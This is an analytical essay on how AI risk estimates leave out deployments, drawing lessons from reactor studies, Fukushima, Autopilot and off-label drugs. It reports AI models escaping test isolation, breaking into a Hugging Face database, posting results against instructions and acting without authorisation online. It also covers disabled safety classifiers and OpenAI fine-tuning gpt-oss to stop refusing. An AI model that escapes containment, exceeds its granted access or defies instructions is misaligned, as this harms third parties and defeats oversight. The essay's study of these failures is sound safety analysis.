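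OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Clymer and colleagues built their 2024 framework around a later step, the decision to deploy a system. An estimate that begins at deployment leaves out anything a model does during training, which matters if it can already act through software at that point. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

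OpenAI divides its assessments by stage and also chooses which harms they cover. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyber attacks and from loss of control. Anthropic's threat models have no separate entry for cyber attacks. OpenAI is still in the early stages of developing an approach to harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence public opinion. Until it has one, a model could pass every review without anyone making a comparable estimate of that risk.

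## Risk in deployments the estimate leaves out

OpenAI says it is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation, so readers of its framework can tell that this risk is missing. Other gaps are much harder to see. This matters for the fourth premise in the case for scoped estimates, which holds if the risk outside the scope is small. Showing that it is small requires first knowing which risks fall outside the scope.

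### Declared, unnoticed and covered on paper

Residual risk is the amount of risk outside the estimate's scope, while completeness uncertainty is not knowing what a risk model has left out. A shop that insures its stock but not its windows has residual risk but almost no completeness uncertainty, because it knows what is uninsured and what a window costs. The maker of a newly invented machine may have completeness uncertainty even after listing every danger, because it can't tell whether the list is complete.

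When the firm estimates its yearly losses from the payment agent, it might state that it excludes fraud by employees. This is a declared omission, so readers can ask who is dealing with employee fraud. The firm might also forget that an outside bookkeeper uses the agent at the end of each month. This omission is unnoticed, and nothing in the estimate would alert a reader to it. Finally, the firm might count on a person to approve every large payment, when somebody in one branch office switched off the approval step during setup and never switched it back on. The estimate would then include that branch's large payments, but on the false assumption that a person approves them.

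When an estimate covers a deployment only on paper, the omission usually goes unnoticed too, but it misleads people more. If the estimate doesn't mention the bookkeeper, a careful reader may still wonder who else uses the agent, but a reader who learns that a person approves every large payment has no reason to ask about the branch office.

### What the first big reactor study left out

Nuclear engineers have argued about omissions like these for fifty years. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, which tried to estimate both how bad a large reactor accident could be and how likely one was. An official study in 1957 had estimated the severity, but people did not then think it possible to estimate the likelihood. The 1975 analysts drew event trees, which trace what might follow a fault such as a broken pipe,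 and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. A real reactor has perhaps billions of paths through such trees, so the analysts had to pick out the few that seemed to matter and drop the rest.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said this could be wrong by a factor of five. An error range like this covers only what is in the model. If the analysts had missed a cause that adds a chance of 1 in 2,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,800. That is more than twice the top of their range, 1 in 4,000, even if every number in the model was right.

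The NRC later asked a group of critics, defenders and newcomers to review the study. The reviewers praised the method but concluded that the error ranges were, in general, "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). They couldn't say by how much, or whether the central estimates were too high or too low.

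Part of the problem lay in hazards that the study nominally covered. Its analysts had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action added negligibly to the total risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged cables that served many safety systems at once. The study did assess this fire, but its analysts derived a whole curve of valve failures from a single observed time to estimate how likely the fire had been to cause a core melt.

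The study's scope was also narrower than its results suggested. Its analysts openly based their work on a detailed examination of two reactors, but they extended the results to 98 others. They made some allowance for the weather and population around each site, but added no uncertainty for differences between reactors. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after one kind of shutdown failure by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this trip in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. The study's figure for that accident could therefore be ten times too low for a reactor without the trip that the study was meant to cover.

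Lewis and colleagues were harshest about how the study dealt with failures that share a cause. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would fail together, the analysts began with a 1 in 10,000 chance for one rod. If the failures are independent, the chance for three is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, it is 1 in a million. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two figures:

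$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the analysts' figure. The analysts didn't know whether the failures had a common cause, so they should have reported a very wide range. Instead, they chose a kind of average that produced a precise-looking number. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

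Critics had noticed some of the gaps before the study came out. According to the NRC (1979), the reviewers found that the study's analysts had failed to acknowledge or had evaded some of the critics' cogent comments. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says they also assumed that builders had followed the designs without flaws, that parts didn't weaken with age and that reactor vessels couldn't fail. The last charge seems too strong, because Lewis and colleagues say the study used a subjective probability for vessel failure, though they agree that nobody had any experience on which to base it.

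The industry defended the central estimate better than the error range. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on work for the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. But it found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), reports that the institute considered the error bounds "perhaps understated" but not necessarily greatly so. That seems hard to reconcile with a factor of 13, since the stated uncertainty was a factor of five.

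### How anyone could know that little is missing

Lewis and colleagues thought that analysts should show "with reasonable assurance" that they had omitted only small contributions to the total risk. They did not ask for a complete list of accidents, which they considered impossible. They treated a contribution as significant if it would at least double the total risk. This standard is useful for the fourth premise because it defines "small" relative to the estimate. If a developer claims a risk of one in a million inside a class, an omitted risk of one in a million is already significant.

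Some reviewers thought the reactor study came close to meeting this standard. By 1978 there had been several hundred reactor-years of relevant operation without a core melt. If near-accidents of kinds the study had missed were common, they should have begun to appear, but none clearly had, except possibly Browns Ferry. These reviewers concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the total risk was far below the limit set by experience.

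Unlike a list of hazards, a record without a core melt is evidence against every cause of core melts, including those nobody has thought of. But it sets only a loose limit on the risk. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a core melt are compatible with a chance of up to 1 in 100 per reactor per year, which is 200 times the study's estimate.

In March 1979, half a year after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the study's figure had been right, the chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years would have been about 2%, though a single accident can't show that the figure was wrong. The accident combined a small loss of coolant with mistakes by the operators, both of which the study had included. The study was better at ranking the dangers it covered than at estimating their total. It had identified both causes of the accident as important, and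 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough attention.

### Six reactors and one wave

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup power supplies. Three of its six reactors melted down. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the plant's probabilistic studies had not addressed flooding from sources inside the buildings, such as a burst pipe, and were too optimistic about how staff would manage an accident. More broadly, the plant's safety analyses had not identified how vulnerable it was to flooding.

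Much of the plant's emergency electrical equipment was in basements, where water from any source could disable several supposedly separate systems at once. Analysts might have discovered this weakness without predicting the tsunami if they had asked what a large leak inside the plant would do.

A better list of hazards would not have been enough, because the plant's owner, TEPCO, already knew that a larger wave was possible. In 2008 it calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima could cause a tsunami reaching more than 15 metres at the site, far above the level the plant could withstand. According to the IAEA, TEPCO took no interim precautions in response to its higher estimates, and the regulator didn't require it to act promptly.

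Safety studies at the time usually covered a single reactor, so they left out another part of the risk, the chance that several reactors would melt down together. If each of six reactors had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year, three or more would melt down in the same year about once in 50 billion years. But if a flood that disables most of them comes once in a thousand years, three or more would melt down together about once in a thousand years. Studying Reactor 1 alone, however carefully, would not reveal this difference, because it comes from what Reactor 1 shares with its neighbours.

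The reactors also made one another's accidents worse. An explosion at Reactor 1 damaged equipment that workers were setting up for Reactor 2. Hydrogen from Reactor 3 travelled through shared pipes into Reactor 4's building, which also exploded. Reactor 4 was shut down for maintenance and had no fuel in its core, so a study of that reactor alone would have put its chance of a core melt at zero.

### AI models under test

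A safety assessment for an AI model's public release covers the version the public will get. Before release, developers also run other versions, often without safeguards so they can measure what the model can do. Some of these tests use models that have never been released to the public. Even a test that uses the same weights as a public product can differ from it in nearly every other part of the deployment class. Several tests went wrong in the summer of 2026.

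Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July. In one, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a test of cyber abilities without their usual guardrails. They got out of an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. In the other case, an unreleased model publicly posted its test results despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew that model, improved its safeguards and then let staff use it again. Axios reported in August that OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

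On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation was hosting the tests, and a mistake in its setup had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to investigate. The office of US Representative Casar (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs, and complains that it has not fully answered whether there were other incidents.

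On 4 August the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing. Here the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. As in the other Anthropic cases, it was running without its cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure its abilities.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that stops a test and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every test. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

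These incidents involved more than one kind of omission. Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April, but it wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", a gap that had gone unnoticed. The internet connection was omitted in a different way. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, and anyone assessing the test would have relied on the same description, so an estimate could have included the test and still missed the connection.

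Transformer reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all mention the internal use of AI models but set no minimum standard for managing the risk. SB 53 requires the largest developers to submit regular private reports on that risk. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. One legal commentator thought that even the attack on Hugging Face would probably not count as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

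None of the summer's incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't show that testing accounts for much of the catastrophic risk. A defender could argue that the omission turned out to be small, although the tests combined some of the most capable models with the weakest safeguards, which is where one would look first for a large omission. The incidents also weaken the claim that a developer would notice a serious problem, as the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that widespread bad behaviour would have shown up in its monitoring, but it discovered the intrusions only after another company's disclosure led it to check old records.

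### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic found another gap in its protection against biological weapons. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers, separate programs that block conversations that could help someone build such a weapon. But until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. Constantin and thezvi both give the report's figures as roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. One conversation can contain many exchanges, so the headline figure of 133 million "chats" probably overstates the number of conversations.

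A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. Many of the outside companies that vetted the contractors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message people had sent on the platforms, as Constantin describes. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

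How reassuring this is depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a harmful conversation. If it catches 90% of them and its mistakes are independent, the chance of it missing both of two harmful conversations is 1%. However, a contractor who disguised a question well enough to get it past Sonnet 5 once could probably do so again. The review makes widespread misuse very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person.

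Anthropic's February report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. In August the company retroactively changed that rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats this change as separate from the rise in the misalignment rating. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower misalignment rating, but it had become less certain of them.

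The revised weapons rating covers the same models at the same date as the first, so new abilities can't explain the increase. Anthropic raised the rating because it learned that a safeguard had been off for eleven months, which its first estimate had left out. The company thinks it very unlikely that this gap increased real-world risk, but it also says that finding the gap makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The rating therefore rose partly because of completeness uncertainty, since finding one such gap should make a company less sure about its other safeguards.

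The August report gives more reasons for doubt, because it describes flaws in two safeguards that an outside reader would have counted as working. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its private reasoning during training, because doing so may teach the model to hide its intentions. But the reasoning kept leaking into the reward calculation, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. More than once, the company believed it had fixed nearly all the leaks, then found more. Filters meant to keep examples of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data had also been misconfigured for several generations of models.

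Anthropic volunteered much of this information and says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Rival companies have published less, but that is not evidence that their safeguards work better.

### Whether a stated scope helps people find the gap

Supporters of scoped estimates reply that when a developer declares what it has left out, other people can see the omission and press someone to fix it. An estimate of the risk from all uses of AI may leave out the same contractors, and nobody will find out, because there is no list of uses to check.

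The 2025 pilot report openly excluded deliberate misuse by people, so readers knew to look for a separate assessment of it. But a declared omission can still be large. The 2023 essay on loss of control attributed about half the risk of an AI catastrophe to other causes, which suggests that Carlsmith's openly limited estimate leaves out a lot. Declaring an omission also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. TEPCO knew about the risk of a large tsunami for about three years before the Fukushima disaster. Anthropic's August report still has no separate threat model for cyber attacks, which thezvi finds odd, although he understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

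Statements of what an estimate leaves out also tend to get lost when other people use the result. Lewis and colleagues found that the reactor study's executive summary, by far its most widely read part, did not emphasize the uncertainties enough or show the full consequences of an accident. Readers of the summary had little chance of learning what the full study had left out. Nuclear regulators have since developed rules for making decisions with incomplete risk models, but those rules help only if the person deciding knows what is missing.

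The reply is less convincing for unnoticed omissions. A global estimate built from a list of hazards will have the same gaps as the list, and probably more. But there are other ways to estimate a total. A count of accidents includes those from every cause, as the reviewers saw in the reactors' operating record. Forecasters who give a single number for all AI catastrophes can also allow for causes they can't name. Their number may be a poor guess, but they don't implicitly treat the risk from unknown causes as zero.

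The operating record is of little use for estimating catastrophic risk from AI. Language models have been in wide public use for about four years. Treated like the reactor record, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above about 53%, and today's models are very different from those of 2022. The record is much more useful for small, frequent losses. If the firm reconciles its bank statements every month, wrong payments made through the bookkeeper it forgot to list will still show up in the total.

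A precise scope can make gaps easier to find if it lists everyone with access to the model. If Anthropic's February report had included such a list, someone might have asked why 50,000 contractors weren't on it. The description "all of the company's models" was too broad to prompt that question.

Declaring the scope doesn't help when the deployment that the estimate misses is nominally within it. A global estimate that relied on the same classifiers would have been wrong in the same way, so this isn't a reason to prefer global estimates. Checking that each safeguard is running can help. A single harmless test message that the classifier was supposed to block, sent through the contractors' platform in May 2025, could have revealed the problem eleven months earlier. Such checks are easier in a narrow class because it has fewer routes to the model, but someone has to know that a route exists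 before they can test it.

The firm could probably check how much its risk estimate for the payment agent leaves out. It can list everyone with a login, try a large payment from every branch and compare the estimate with its accounts. It may then be reasonably sure that it has left out little. A developer that claims a very low risk of catastrophe from all its models is much further from that assurance. One forgotten group of users was enough to change Anthropic's rating, and the company now expects there may be other such gaps.

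## Systems that leave the class in which they were assessed

The third premise in the case for scoped estimates is that the system stays in the class in which it was assessed. Even an estimate that covers every user and safeguard at the time of writing can be wrong a month later if the system leaves that class. Whether it stays depends mostly on what people do after the assessment, and those who could notice a change often can't stop it.

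### Four ways out

| What happens | Who could notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Users connect new tools | The firm's IT staff; the developer, in part | The firm, by withholding logins; the developer, by closing the account |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | The developer, if the training runs on its service; otherwise perhaps only the person doing it | The developer, on its own service; otherwise whoever holds the copy |
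| The weights get out | Everyone, after a release; possibly no one, after a theft | The developer, but only beforehand |
| Use grows or shifts | The firm, for its own use; the developer, for its total traffic | Either, by limiting use |

New tools are the easiest of these for the firm to control, since it decides who gets a login for the payment system. The developer is in a weaker position because it may see the model call a tool named "submit form" without knowing whether the form orders stationery or transfers money.

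Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It can change how the model behaves while the product looks the same. The firm might train its payment agent on old invoices to make it faster, and accidentally make it less likely to question a strange request. The developer can inspect the examples and test the result if the firm fine-tunes through the developer's service, but a firm with its own copy of the weights has to do both itself.

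Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the filters, payment caps and user checks that run outside it. If nobody notices the theft, the developer will keep publishing estimates that describe only some of the copies in use. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Wiblin says it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. This is only his opinion, and he gives no evidence for it, though a successful theft might not leave much.

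Growth is harder to spot because nobody has to do anything unusual. The payment agent's clean test was consistent with up to 100 failures a year at 10 million calls. If the firm buys a competitor and makes 40 million calls a year, the same result is consistent with up to 400, even though the model, tools and safeguards are unchanged. The kind of use can also drift, and employees who began by asking the assistant about office policy may start asking it about contracts or their health. Even developers learn about such changes late. Lord Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, told British MPs in October 2026 that the company was "learning a lot as we go about how these models are used", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

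A firm can make drift easier to notice by defining the class to include limits on use. For example, it could reassess the agent when calls double or when foreign invoices exceed 2% of the total. Anthropic's pilot report set similar limits on changes to its models, with numerical thresholds beyond which its claim would no longer apply.

### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

The best measurements of people using a system outside its class come from driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps the car's distance from the one ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla says the driver must directly supervise Autopilot, so its class includes an attentive driver as well as suitable roads and weather.

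The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Autopilot for nearly three years. In the closing report on about two million cars, NHTSA (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes up to August 2023. The investigators set aside 489 of these, mostly because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

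| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA describes only the loss-of-grip crashes as involving use outside Tesla's recommendations for road conditions. All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were in the first group, where the main problem was that drivers weren't watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. It also reports that in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators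 established how the driver reacted, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

Autopilot checked whether drivers were engaged, but the checks measured something easier to detect than attention, and the drivers who crashed had passed them. The same thing could happen at a firm that requires a person to approve every large payment. Its records will show that somebody clicked "approve" even if nobody read the invoice.

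NHTSA blamed a mismatch in Autopilot's design. The system encouraged drivers to trust it by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on, but it had only weak controls to keep them attentive. It also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and turned Autosteer off if they persisted. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. A system's design can therefore lead people to use it outside the class in which it was assessed. This is a particular worry for AI agents because the risk estimate may depend on people checking an agent's work, and they have less reason to check as the agent gets better.

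These counts don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because that depends on how often people crashed for the distance they drove with it. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data left the crash rate uncertain. The cars mostly sent reports when a device such as an airbag went off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Tesla received no report of some severe crashes because the car had no signal or the crash broke its antenna. If a carmaker with a live connection to its cars can miss severe crashes, a software company is likely to miss many bad decisions that people make with its model's help.

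The investigation was also limited in scope. NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, including 75 that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, a different Tesla system. One of those 75 crashes was fatal.

Tesla recalled all the cars in December 2023 and changed their software over the air. As quoted by Teslarati, the remedy included more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways (roads without junctions or cross-traffic), and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These measures discourage use outside the class, but a driver who hasn't been suspended can still use Autosteer on ordinary streets. In an April 2024 letter, the Office of Senator Markey complained that in many vehicles "nothing prevents" drivers from using partial automation outside its operational design domain.

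When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the agency cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. In October 2024 it began a separate preliminary inquiry into collisions in poor visibility with Full Self-Driving switched on. NHTSA (2026) lists that inquiry as closed on 18 March 2026, but this doesn't show that the agency found nothing wrong. NHTSA can close a preliminary inquiry by replacing it with a fuller one, as it did with Autopilot in 2022.

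Waymo keeps its own taxis inside their domain, but Tesla relied on its customers to keep Autopilot in its class, and many didn't. The third premise is much more plausible for systems like Waymo's. An estimate for a system that relies on its users to stay in its class has to include a forecast of how often they will ignore the instructions.

### Drugs that doctors prescribe for something else

In medicine, a drug can legally leave the class in which it was assessed, and this routinely happens through off-label prescribing. American regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, which appear on its label. But *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains that once a drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it to any patient for any use.

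*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) measured how often physicians prescribed 160 widely used drugs off-label in 2001. Off-label prescribing accounted for 21% of use, and 73% of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an anticonvulsant, 83% of use was off-label, so a safety assessment that covered only its approved uses would have left out most of its use.

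The share hasn't fallen since. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* puts it at 25% in American data from 2016 to 2021, though with a different method. New uses also appear quickly. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use accounted for up to 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval.

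Much off-label prescribing is good medicine. Researchers have often left children and pregnant women out of trials, so a doctor treating them may have no approved drug to prescribe. Radley and colleagues' study did not assess patient safety, as Dartmouth Medicine notes. The study of 2016–2021 data found that people who used drugs off-label, or against a warning, were in worse health, but very ill patients may be more likely to receive drugs in these ways because the approved ones have failed. An AI system used outside the class in which it was assessed may likewise be safe, but the risk estimate gives no reason to think so.

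Off-label use of a drug is probably a smaller change than most changes to an AI system, because the drug itself stays the same. A pill that damages the liver in epileptic patients may well do so in patients with back pain, so some of the earlier evidence still applies. Fine-tuning an AI system changes the model itself, and adding a new tool changes the harm its mistakes can cause.

Medicine also has better ways of noticing when a drug is used outside its label. The label is public, so anyone can check whether it covers a use. A licensed doctor decides on each use and can lose that licence. Radley and colleagues could do their study because a national database matched prescriptions to diagnoses. Britain marks new drugs with a black triangle to tell doctors to be careful with them. Radley's team cited this practice as a precedent, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2006).

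AI has no equivalent of the database. A developer may hold records of what people typed, which can be far more detailed than a prescription, but these often don't show what the answer was for, and almost never show whether it did harm. Nobody can combine different companies' records to find out how often people use general-purpose models for, say, medical dosing. Medicine's system also has large gaps, and Radley and colleagues called for more monitoring of drugs after approval, but that system can at least produce a number like 21%. For most AI models, no outsider could say what share of use falls outside the class the developer assessed, and many developers have never defined a class precisely enough for that share to have a definite value.

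### Models that other companies host

Noticing a problem only helps if somebody can act on it. For an AI model, that depends on who runs the computers.

On 13 October 2026 a House of Commons committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if British intelligence or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could halt the model's training or release if it controlled the model, but that it doesn't always have control when somebody else makes the model available. Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, TVN24's Polish report on the hearing, attributes the caveat about outside hosts to both men.

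The reservation affects estimates as well as emergencies. Suppose a developer's estimate relies on its own staff watching for misuse and closing accounts. If another company hosts the model, the estimate depends on that company watching just as closely, which the developer may be unable to check.

The British government couldn't have stepped in. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the same committee that the institute can't block the release of a model it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

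The US government has shown that it can shut off a hosted model. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it had to cut off everyone. This is good evidence that a developer can stop a model it serves from data centres, but also that it may be unable to enforce a narrower class, even one as simple as "American users only", when it has never needed to sort its users that way.

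Several governments have since considered powers like these. In November 2026, an expert panel in California recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown and requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The demonstration may be more useful than the power to order a shutdown, because it would show in advance which copies a developer can't reach. The British government had rejected a kill switch in September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson says that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from misusing them elsewhere.

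### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can shut down every copy. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which favours more open releases, points out that any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and that users can modify it and run it on their own machines. The developer sets only one of the six parts of a deployment class, the model, and anyone who fine-tunes the model changes that part too.

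In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked whether Meta and Microsoft could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. Meta's Rob Sherman replied by describing the company's guide to responsible use and the duties of those who deploy its models, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*. Anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the guide. Sherman returned to Parliament for the October 2026 hearing. The report that followed, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that open-weight models are "difficult to control once released" and lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British policy. The committee wants a regulator that can delay or prohibit deployment, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*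 reports. With open-weight models, the regulator would have to use that power before the weights are published.

A developer that can't keep its model in a class can still make a useful claim if it can show that even the worst use is tolerable. Suppose the model might end up in any of several settings, where setting *i* has probability $p_i$ and a risk of $r_i$. The overall risk is an average, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

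$$\sum_i p_i\,r_i \;\leq\; \max_i\, r_i$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the probabilities. In the earlier example, a 5% chance that some team would connect the text-only assistant to the payment system put the firm's risk at about 51 in a million. The worst-case bound is the risk with the connection in place, 1,000 in a million. This is about twenty times the first estimate, but it still holds if the 5% was a bad guess and every team connects the assistant. If the firm can accept a risk of 1,000 in a million, it doesn't need to enforce the boundary of the class.

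### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied this idea before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing whether the released version refuses harmful requests does not measure the relevant risk, because attackers will fine-tune it. So they played the part of a group of attackers with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

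The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking. They compared these versions with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

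One of the biology tests shows why testing the released model wasn't enough. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the hostile training, it scored higher than the human experts.

The retrained model scored lower than o3 on all but one of the biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, and led by a single point on that one. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests some existing open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss did without its browser. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

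The extra training did little to improve the models' hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed this to general weaknesses, such as wasting time and abandoning good approaches, which training on hacking puzzles didn't fix. They concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the most dangerous abilities. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

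A team of testers can establish only a lower limit on what can be achieved, because someone else may do better, unless the testers tried harder or knew more than any later attacker will. In that case, their result also works as an upper limit. OpenAI had a good claim to meeting this condition in 2025, since it used its own best training methods. But Wallace and colleagues list ways in which they may have fallen short, including small training datasets and simple supporting software. They also didn't try putting back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

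An attacker who keeps trying could also get further than a single attempt suggests. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles. That many tries would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but someone could make that many in private when searching published code for weaknesses.

The estimate also has to hold for as long as people keep copies of gpt-oss, because nobody can withdraw it. Training methods are improving and computing is getting cheaper, so a worst case measured in August 2025 may not be the worst case in 2028.

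When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models, they didn't give those models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. A more serious objection, which they raise themselves, is that small steps add up. If every developer is allowed to beat the best existing open model by three points, ten releases can raise the level by thirty, and each developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference. They therefore recommend also looking at the absolute level of risk.

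A worst-case bound removes the need for the third premise, but it supports a release only if the worst case is acceptable. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues. A developer would then need safeguards that survive fine-tuning. OpenAI tried one by roughly halving some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

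### European law and the change of purpose

The law can assign responsibility for a model that leaves its class, even where nobody can keep it there. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives false information, the company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

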